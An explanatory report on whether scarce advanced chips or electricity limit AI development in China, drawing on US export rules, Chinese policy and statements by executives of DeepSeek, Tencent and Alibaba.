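# Power or chips: what Chinese AI firms and the Chinese government say limits AI in China

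## What it means for chips or electricity to limit AI in China

Companies build and run artificial intelligence models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need a large and steady supply of electricity. China has the electricity, but the chips are harder to get. According to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, roughly a third of the world's output and 2.4 times as much as the United States. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips, especially those of the American firm Nvidia, and since 2025 the Chinese government has added its own limits.

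Leaders of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the internet groups Tencent and Alibaba have said they cannot get enough advanced chips. China's government treats abundant electricity as a national strength and steers data centres towards regions where it is most plentiful. Whether these views conflict depends on what it means to "limit" AI.

### Chips and electricity at a single site

Compute is the amount of calculation available for building and running AI models. The chips that provide it use electricity and give off heat, and cooling them takes more electricity. Nvidia rates its H200 chip at up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a site with a 15-megawatt supply can run about 10,000 H200s.

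Suppose the owner of that site has only 6,000 chips. They draw 9 megawatts, and the other 6 go unused. A bigger grid connection would not raise the site's output, but 600 more chips would raise it by a tenth. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, meaning that more chips would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. If the owner has C chips that each need power p, and a total power supply of P, the number of chips that can run is the smaller of C and P/p. Buying 4,000 more chips would make the two equal, and beyond that point only more power would raise output.

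The price of electricity is not in that formula. Cheaper power lowers the cost of running 6,000 chips but does not increase the number of chips. The savings might pay for more chips, if a supplier is allowed to sell them.

The formula also ignores differences between chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) noted that Nvidia's chips do more work per unit of electricity than their Chinese counterparts. A site that switches to Chinese chips therefore needs more power for the same compute, so plentiful electricity could matter even to a firm that is short of good chips.

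### Training and inference

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and processing one token for a user takes about 2N. Inference has therefore used about as much compute as training once the model has processed 3D tokens for users. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. A popular service can process more than that, and it needs more chips as its audience grows.

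Training and inference also call for different hardware. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model at once and exchange results after every step, so a slow link or a failed machine can hold up all the others. Developers therefore want fast, well-connected chips in one place, with mature software to coordinate them. Inference is easier to divide because requests are independent and each usually needs only one server or a handful. Machines handling different requests can be in different cities and come from different makers, but they still need enough fast memory to hold the model and read through it for every new token.

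Chinese policy reportedly reflects this difference. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Reuters repeated the report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are better suited to inference than to the largest training runs, so the order probably reflects demand from users. A firm in this position may have enough chips to serve its customers but too few to train its next model.

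### Why the answer varies by place, firm and year

Hong Kong may be the reverse of the example above, with chips but not enough power to run them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August 2026 that Chinese regulators want most of each company's H200s kept off the mainland and have pointed buyers towards Hong Kong. Its headline added that the city "can't power them". Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage there. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 900 megawatts. Xu (2026), in *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought*, had already urged the city to manage the competing energy demands of AI and the public. A company could thus have unused power at a site in western China and chips in Hong Kong that it cannot power.

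In the United States, too, power is a more common complaint than chips. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) lists electricity supply and local governance as major constraints on new data centres, and Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build. Much of the discussion of electricity as the bottleneck for AI comes from American companies describing American conditions, so it does not fully apply to China.

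Chinese firms have uneven access to chips. Washington has licensed only about ten of them to buy the H200. The rest must rent, use domestic chips or turn to the unofficial market. One of Reuters' sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on that market by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier.

The balance can also shift over time. Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reported that he predicted in November 2025 that the world would have too much computing power rather than too little. Ren was talking about a coming era, so his prediction is compatible with a shortage today.

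### How advanced chips became scarce

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has been expanding its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The equipment controls limit China's domestic supply by holding back the Chinese factories that would make substitutes for Nvidia's products.

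Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the US limits. The Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In September 2025 Beijing itself banned certain Nvidia chips, and by early November it had also barred foreign AI chips from new data centre projects that had received any state funds, Semafor reported, drawing on the Financial Times and Reuters. The September ban raised electricity costs for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and local governments introduced subsidies to offset them.

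In December 2025 President Donald Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which is older than the Blackwell line that the US still bars from direct export to China. In January 2026 the US began reviewing applications case by case, and the arrangement put a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

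Few chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also had to approve every purchase. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips.

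Chinese firms had another way to get compute, which was to rent it from data centres abroad. Washington moved against this in November 2026. The stated aim, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and works in two main ways:

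- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Exporters also need a licence to supply a data centre in any foreign country if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

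The second provision most directly affects renting. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese company can still rent a modest cluster without bringing the data centre under the rule, but a large training run needs thousands of chips. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

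In response, rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell chip, fell within days as Asian data centres looked for American customers, according to Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Nvidia has also stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November. Kress said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but that its forecast included none. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The statement covered only Hopper products. Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that in August Nvidia was planning to ship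 a small number of new chips tailored to Chinese customers by the end of the year.

Some restricted chips reach China despite US export controls. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's testimony to the US Senate covered smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That would be about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, or fewer if many are Blackwell models, which use more power. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. This gap shows that a large indirect trade exists, but not how many AI chips it includes, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers and the two governments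 count goods that pass through third countries differently.

### Which government is responsible for which shortage

One way to separate the two sets of restrictions is by whose permission is missing. Washington has not given permission for Blackwell chips, large rentals abroad, or the tools that would let Chinese factories make better chips.

Through most of 2026, the limit on H200s in China came mainly from Beijing. Each licensed firm could buy up to 100,000, according to a Financial Times figure repeated by Tom's Hardware, or as many as a million chips for about ten firms. The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. If both figures are right, the Chinese government was prepared to admit less than a fifth of the chips that the US government had agreed to let Nvidia export. Both figures come from unnamed sources, but the stockpile in Hong Kong is consistent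 with them. The situation has been less clear since Nvidia's halt in November, because nobody has explained the halt.

US controls and China's limits on imports are related causes of the chip shortage. Beijing holds back imports partly because US controls have given it good reason to worry about relying on American technology. It also wants customers for domestic chips. Chinese AI firms are affected by both policies, so an executive's complaint about scarce chips or a high price on the unofficial market does not by itself show which government caused the shortage.

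### The two positions

The AI firms say they could do more now if they had more advanced chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the US embargo would slow AI down but that domestic supply would catch up, according to Caixin's report on Tencent's results, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). The government says abundant, cheap electricity is a national strength that China can use to build its AI industry, increasingly with domestic chips.

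The two sides mostly disagree about whether abundant power can make up for a weak supply of chips. Neither appears to have argued that a national power shortage is holding back Chinese AI.

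## The AI firms' case that chips are the bottleneck

In July 2024, an interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether the company planned to raise money. Liang answered that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in *Deepseek*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

Liang mentioned other handicaps in the same interview. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, which made about four times the compute for the same result. Better software could make up for some of the missing chips, and DeepSeek was working on improving its own. Liang also thought that Chinese companies lacked the confidence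 to innovate and did not know how to organise talented people.

### DeepSeek's shortage in numbers

Liang gave far more detail in May 2026, when he spoke to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). A transcript, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended a second funding round partly because the posts had frustrated Liang. This report makes it less likely that the transcript is a complete fabrication, but the text contains many garbled words, and any single figure could be wrong.

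According to the transcript, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, the family that includes the H200. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang described DeepSeek as one to two years behind the United States with a twentieth of the compute. The comparison is loose because he did not say whose compute he meant and gave several estimates of the lag, the shortest being six months. In 2024 ChinaTalk repeated a higher guess by the analyst Dylan Patel, that DeepSeek could draw on more than 50,000 H-series chips through High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. Some of those may have been slower export versions, or chips that High-Flyer used itself.

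DeepSeek had 50 billion yuan, more than Liang thought it could spend on chips that year. He told the investors that he would happily turn all the money from the round into chips within six months but did not expect to manage it. He would consider spending 20 billion yuan on chips that year an excellent result for the purchasing department. He was willing to pay a premium because, at the prices DeepSeek charged for access to its models, new equipment paid for itself in about ten months.

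Scarcity also means that the same money buys fewer chips. At the unofficial price of H200 servers in late October 2026, 20 billion yuan would buy roughly 27,000 H200 chips, down from about 80,000 a year earlier. Liang said the gap with the United States existed because Chinese companies could not buy enough chips and had less capital to invest.

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number of these active parameters determines how much calculation a token takes. Liang estimated this number at about 800 billion for the largest American models and tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the American ones, not counting chips for research. Even the whole 50 billion yuan would not be enough.

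As a rough estimate, training 800 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. At 16-bit precision, a GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an H-series chip, the H100, about 10¹⁵. If both sustain 40 per cent of those speeds, 50,000 GB300s would finish in about 17 days and 20,000 H100s in about 104. More training data would lengthen both runs in proportion.

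DeepSeek could therefore probably train such a model on its existing chips if it gave up almost everything else for several months. Liang conceded that it could force through a run of that size but said it could not do enough research beforehand. Developers test many designs on smaller runs before committing to a large one, and a company with few chips can run fewer tests. He said DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what its chips could train, and had not come near the point where making models larger stops improving them.

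Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, while the big internet companies were probably getting more than 100,000. Liang counted four Huawei cards as equal to one GB300, so DeepSeek's share was worth about 4,000 GB300s, or 8 per cent of what he thought the large model required. He wanted the cards mainly to help Huawei develop its software. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights his explanation that the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant chips". DeepSeek may therefore have been better supplied than a firm of its size that followed the rules.

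### Where chips were not Liang's main concern

The chip shortage Liang described mostly affected research and training. He expected revenue from business customers to depend on demand rather than compute while the technology stayed at its present level. He thought further price cuts would add little use because customers already found DeepSeek cheap. He was not entirely consistent, though, because elsewhere in the meeting he said annual revenue of several hundred million dollars would require both more demand and more chips.

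Even in research, chips were not the only obstacle. Liang considered continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its initial training, the next big problem for the field. Work on it needed ideas and only a few chips. Preparing high-quality training data was slow, and neither money nor chips would fix that. He told investors that the only serious threat to DeepSeek was losing its staff, and that other setbacks would delay it by perhaps a year.

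Liang was also optimistic about domestic chips, predicting that within a year it would be clear that their hardware and software were good enough and that only production capacity was lacking. DeepSeek was using TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to move code away from Nvidia's software but reduces performance by 1 to 2 per cent. Liang expected production to remain the limit from 2026 to 2028 but doubted that it would still be one in five years.

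Liang had reasons to emphasise compute in front of investors. A shortage of chips explains why DeepSeek trails American companies without blaming its researchers, and it gives investors' money an obvious use. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes him attributing even the differences in talent to compute, an explanation that suits a chief executive who has to keep his staff. But other remarks weakened his pitch. He told outside investors, who were putting up roughly 30 billion yuan alongside 20 billion of his own, that he would struggle to spend the money, that demand would limit his sales, and that he could not afford to match the largest American models. The host also asked them not to pass on the number of chips, so Liang was probably not using that figure to lobby the public or either government.

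### Tencent's spending fell short, then jumped

Tencent's accounts provide a check on what its executives say. Its capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as servers and data centres) was 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24 per cent less than a year earlier and under 7 per cent of revenue. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reported that the company would miss its target of keeping capital expenditure in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue for the year.

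On the earnings call, an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too timidly in AI. Its president, Martin Lau, replied that the company had enough chips for its own needs, Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. The shortage affected the cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, because Tencent served its own products first when chips were scarce. Lau said that cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster.

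In March 2026 Lau told reporters that Tencent's capital expenditure for all of 2025 was about 79 billion yuan. Mo and Kim (2026) of Reuters reported that this was 2 billion yuan more than in 2024 but less than Tencent had planned, because it could not get enough advanced chips.

Tencent later accepted lower profits to get computing equipment, which makes it less likely that the company had missed its spending target out of caution and blamed suppliers to avoid admitting it. Its capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and equal to 39 per cent of the quarter's revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Operating profit fell by 6 per cent on the company's preferred measure, but would have risen by 8 per cent without its new AI products.

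The jump from 13.0 billion yuan to 81.4 billion a year later exaggerates how much more equipment Tencent gained. Lau said that prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027. Tencent actually paid 65.1 billion yuan in the quarter, and James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that prepayments had made even that figure unusually large. But even if everything Tencent bought had tripled in price, as H200 servers did on the unofficial market, 81.4 billion yuan would still have bought twice as much as 13.0 billion did a year earlier. The jump shows that by 2026 a rich company could get a good deal of equipment if it paid enough, but it doesn't prove that chips alone held Tencent back in 2025, because Tencent may also have become more ambitious in the meantime.

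On 18 November 2026 Lau said the latest US restrictions were an obstacle for every Chinese company because they reduced the advanced compute available abroad, whether a company rented it or built its own data centres. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to release. He thought the domestic supply chain was fully capable of supporting inference because Tencent's models were efficient. In the long run, he expected all Chinese AI companies to depend on domestic chips.

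Mitchell added that he had not yet seen the restrictions harm the cloud business, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). He spoke two days after Washington announced the new rule, too early to judge its effects, but his remarks about the previous year are more informative. He said domestic chips were processing far more tokens than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier, and that the company was still adding capacity from Chinese suppliers.

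In late 2025, Tencent had enough chips for its own models but too few to rent out. A year later, its cloud business seemed unharmed, but its next model faced a delay. Domestic chips can explain much of this change, because they ease the shortage for inference, while the largest training runs still depend on chips that Tencent gets abroad.

### Alibaba's demand and its own chips

For about a year, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that demand is running ahead of supply. In November 2025 he dismissed worries about overinvestment. Alibaba had spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in four quarters, and Wu said its plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years "might be on the small side", as Sun (2025) reported. In August 2026 he said the industry did not expect the shortage of AI compute to ease much before 2030, according to Guancha's *阿里CEO：AI算力投入预计在三年内回本*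 (2026).

Alibaba kept growing despite the shortage. Its cloud revenue from outside customers rose 29 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 64 per cent in the third. Chips could still have been the main limit on its growth if customers wanted even more computing, as Wu maintains. He and Liang seem to disagree about demand, but their companies sell different services. DeepSeek charges for the use of its own models, while Alibaba also rents computing to many other companies, some of which train their own models.

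Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 60 per cent more than a year earlier. According to Chen (2026), *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*, the company's reasons included a faster expansion of compute, rising prices for chip components and the timing of purchases. Capital expenditure fell from 67.7 billion yuan in the previous quarter. Wang (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, cautions against reading much into one quarter, because chips arrive in batches.

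Wu made his most concrete statement about supply on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington announced its rule on remote access. He expected the rule to affect Alibaba's products and services in the coming year, and gave a cloud growth target of 30 to 45 per cent for the financial year that starts in April 2027. Wang describes this as a cut from 50 per cent, although Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reported that the target "remains" at that level. Wu expected growth to exceed 50 per cent again in the second half of 2028. He said that compute was still in short supply, according to iFeng Finance's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

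Alibaba intends to fill the gap with chips from T-Head, its own design unit. The full text of Wu's prepared remarks, in CFi's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026), sets out the plan:

- The current chip, the M890, is in large-scale commercial use, in systems that Alibaba launched in August.
- The V900, with three times the M890's computing performance, should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba plans to offer large clusters of them commercially in the second.
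- The J900 should follow in 2028.

Wu said that Alibaba was already training the next version of Qwen, its main family of models, on T-Head chips. He expected the chips to be fully capable of the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, and T-Head to provide most of Alibaba's new AI chips from that year. T-Head's best chips would go first to training, for Alibaba and close partners, and Alibaba would buy other chips for inference, including from other Chinese makers.

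If this works, Alibaba will avoid the problem Lau described at Tencent. For now it is mostly a plan. Wu's prepared remarks don't include the number of chips T-Head produces, so it is impossible to calculate from them how much of the shortage those chips will cover. iFeng Finance points out that supply will be tight until the new chips arrive in large numbers.

Alibaba also has more than one reason to talk about scarcity. Wu can blame slower growth on the new US rule. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho thought that scarce compute could support Alibaba's cloud prices and profit margins, so a long shortage would partly benefit Alibaba, which rents out servers. Wu's prediction for 2030 came with an assurance to investors that AI equipment would pay for itself within three years. On domestic chips, Alibaba has an interest in making T-Head's prospects sound good because T-Head has filed confidentially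 for a stock market listing. Wu's admission that growth would slow is more credible than his praise for T-Head, because the admission was unwelcome to shareholders.

### What the executives said about electricity

Neither Wu's prepared remarks nor Yicai's two reports on Tencent's call mention electricity. This is only weak evidence that power is plentiful, because executives on these calls talk about what they want investors to hear and what analysts ask. They could easily leave out an electricity cost that was annoying but manageable, and no analyst appears to have asked whether power was limiting their AI work.

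Alibaba's long-term target is more informative because it is set in terms of electrical capacity. In September 2026 the company said it aimed to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Two months later Wu said that it might lower the target. If Alibaba were struggling to get power, he could naturally have said so then, but he instead cited large changes in government policy on compute in different regions, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Tencent's spending also suggests that power is not the bottleneck, since a company that expected to lack power for its servers would have little reason to keep buying them at close to the current rate through 2027.

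Liang counted electricity as an advantage for China. He expected China eventually to produce the most AI at the lowest price, as it does with many manufactured goods, because it would have the most electricity and the most production capacity, possibly including for chips. The government makes a similar argument, but Liang was describing a future in which China can make enough chips.

Liang also saw a limit to how much electricity he would be willing to use. When an investor asked how quickly today's chips would become obsolete, he said Huawei's 950 would be good in 2026 and acceptable in 2027, but would probably use too much power after that. He would write off Huawei's cards over three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia's.

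## The government's case for building on cheap electricity

The government argues that China has enough electricity to run the inefficient domestic chips that Liang planned to write off within three years. If a domestic chip does less work than an American one and uses more electricity doing it, a data centre can install more of them while China's chipmakers catch up.

### How much power China can spare

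China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. Yew and Wen report that in 2025 China added more than three times France's total generating capacity. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 gigawatts, two-thirds of it renewable.

Chinese data centres used only about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of national consumption, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Communist Party-run newspaper Global Times. The article cites official projections that they will use about 800 billion by 2030, or roughly 6 per cent. American data centres used 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case projects that they will use 649 billion kilowatt-hours, or 11.8 per cent, by 2030. On these figures, Chinese data centres would use more electricity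 than American ones in 2030 but about half as large a share of the national supply.

Other forecasts for China are lower. The Beijing Institute of Technology expects about 526 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, according to China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026). Even the official projection, which implies an increase of 630 billion kilowatt-hours in five years, looks manageable. If the 1,000 gigawatts of new renewables averaged 15 per cent of full power, a cautious assumption for a mix of wind and solar, they would generate about 1.3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, twice the increase.

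Data centres will have to share that electricity with factories and electric cars. Factories need far more of it than data centres do. Yuan (2025) notes in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* that factory demand grew by 300 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 alone. A national shortage caused by AI therefore seems unlikely this decade, although a city or site can still run short.

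### More chips in place of better ones

Chinese technologists were making this argument before the government built it into its energy plans. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, said that electricity was the bottleneck for AI in the United States but not in China. At the same event, Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, told the audience to assume that China's computing power would be limited and to abandon the idea that it needed the most advanced chips to lead in AI, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*.

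Zhang argued that phones and industrial devices need advanced chips to run AI well because they have little room and little power. Data centres have far more of both, so Zhang proposed using China's fibre and mobile networks to move the work to the cloud, where pooled chips could run on the country's abundant electricity.

Zhang had cloud services to sell, but pooling does save chips, because a server can work for one user while another is idle. However, developers already train large models in data centres, so Zhang's proposal does little for a company like DeepSeek that cannot get enough chips for training.

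Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, made a case that bears more directly on training. In *The More Open a Country Is, the More It Will Drive Our* (2025), an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, he said that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that the company made up for this with mathematics and by linking chips into clusters, with practical results. "There's actually no need to worry about the chip issue," he said, in the English version quoted by Asia Times.

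Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so that they can compete with a top Nvidia system that has far fewer. More chips draw more power, and Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) argues that cheap electricity frees Huawei from engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve. But Trivium also says that AI data centre construction will take off only once China resolves its problems with chip supply.

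*练秋湖畔贝壳图书馆漫谈* (2025), Huawei's minutes of the November 2025 meeting, records why Ren predicted a surplus of computing power. A doctoral student from Princeton had asked how to cope with scarce computing resources. Ren replied that Huawei could extrapolate supply from its planned chips, the 950, 960 and 970, but that nobody could forecast demand well, so a surplus was bound to come. This does not follow, because demand that nobody can forecast might just as easily outgrow supply. Ren was less optimistic later in the meeting, when he said that necessity had forced Huawei to rely on itself and that in many areas it was at least a generation behind the chips other Chinese companies used.

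State media have turned the argument into a comparison with the United States. Li compares AI to a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and says electricity is America's shortest stave. Part of the evidence is an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that US grid operators will serve only about 28 per cent of the more than 1,000 gigawatts that data centres have requested. That figure overstates the shortage because developers often file several requests for one project. American companies have their own reasons to agree with Li. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China while urging Washington to speed up power plant construction.

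### East Data West Computing

The main policy for bringing data centres to the electricity is East Data West Computing. The National Development and Reform Commission and three other departments launched it in February 2022 with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) sets out how they divide the work:

- Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia take work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup.
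- The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and the Chengdu-Chongqing area serve users who need quick responses, for example in telemedicine and factory networks.

The planners were responding to a shortage in the east, where most data centres were. Sun Wei, an official at the commission, said that scarce land and energy there threatened the centres' further growth, according to China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022). The west had land and plenty of renewable energy. Much of the region is also cool, which cuts the cost of cooling servers.

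Training suits the western hubs because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. Much inference suits them too, because a chatbot usually takes seconds to write an answer and distance adds little to the wait. Data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Services that must react within a few milliseconds, such as machinery control, still need servers nearby. Local governments are now planning for remote inference. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan from June, includes clusters of more than 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, in the far west, to serve as low-cost "token factories".

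The government tightened the programme in 2024 with an action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. Developers were to give the clusters priority when siting large new data centres. The plan's targets for the end of 2025 included placing at least 60 per cent of new computing capacity in the hubs and filling at least 60 per cent of data centre racks nationwide. The second target suggests that officials were already worried about empty racks.

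The plan also set a target for power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. At a score of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much electricity as the computing equipment. The plan called for a national average below 1.5, which was not demanding because the average had already fallen to 1.48 by the end of an earlier three-year plan, according to Yuan. Large data centres had a stricter target of 1.25.

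Better cooling can offset some of the extra electricity that domestic chips need. If a domestic chip needs 40 per cent more electricity than an Nvidia chip for the same work, running it in a data centre that scores 1.25 would take 1.75 units of electricity for every unit that the Nvidia chip itself needs. Running the Nvidia chip in an average data centre would take 1.48 units. The difference would shrink from 40 to 18 per cent, although a company could put the Nvidia chip in the better data centre too.

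New data centres must also get 80 per cent of their power from renewable sources, according to TechRadar's *China is shifting its new data centers to rural Eastern locations*. The energy plan that the government released in June 2026 goes further by treating computing as demand that the power system should plan for. Ma (2026) notes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the plan promotes "green direct connection", which links data centres to clean power and did not appear in the previous plan.

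Ma thinks Beijing also wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power. The largest clusters are in regions where grid operators most often cut wind and solar output because they cannot use it all. Some of China's electricity is therefore cheap because it is generated where or when demand is too low. A nearby data centre solves the location problem, but it solves the timing problem only if it has batteries or another supply for calm nights, or can postpone work, though leaving expensive chips idle is costly.

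China Daily reports that by June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) At 16-bit precision, that is equivalent to about 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100s. Running constantly at 1.5 kilowatts each, they would use 29 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than 0.3 per cent of the electricity China generates. Domestic chips might need twice as much, which would still be less than 0.6 per cent.

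The clearest sign that the programme itself has worked is that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The growth in national capacity is harder to credit to the programme because the total includes data centres across the country, and because the growth also depended on obtaining chips.

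### Half-price electricity for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Several technology groups had complained to regulators about the cost of running Huawei's and Cambricon's chips.

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Timsina (2025) wrote in *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* that Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. Many other outlets repeated it without adding independent evidence.

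How much the discount helps depends on how much extra electricity the domestic chips use, and secondhand reports differ on the amount. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* says the chips use 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens. Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* describes them as 30 to 50 per cent less efficient. Read literally, that is a larger handicap, because a chip that does half as much work per unit of electricity needs twice as much electricity for the same work.

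| Domestic chip compared with the H20 | Electricity for the same tokens (H20 = 100) | Bill at half price (H20 at full price = 100) | Discount needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more electricity | 130 | 65 | 23% |
| 40% more electricity | 140 | 70 | 29% |
| 50% more electricity | 150 | 75 | 33% |
| 30% less work per unit | 143 | 71 | 30% |
| 50% less work per unit | 200 | 100 | 50% |

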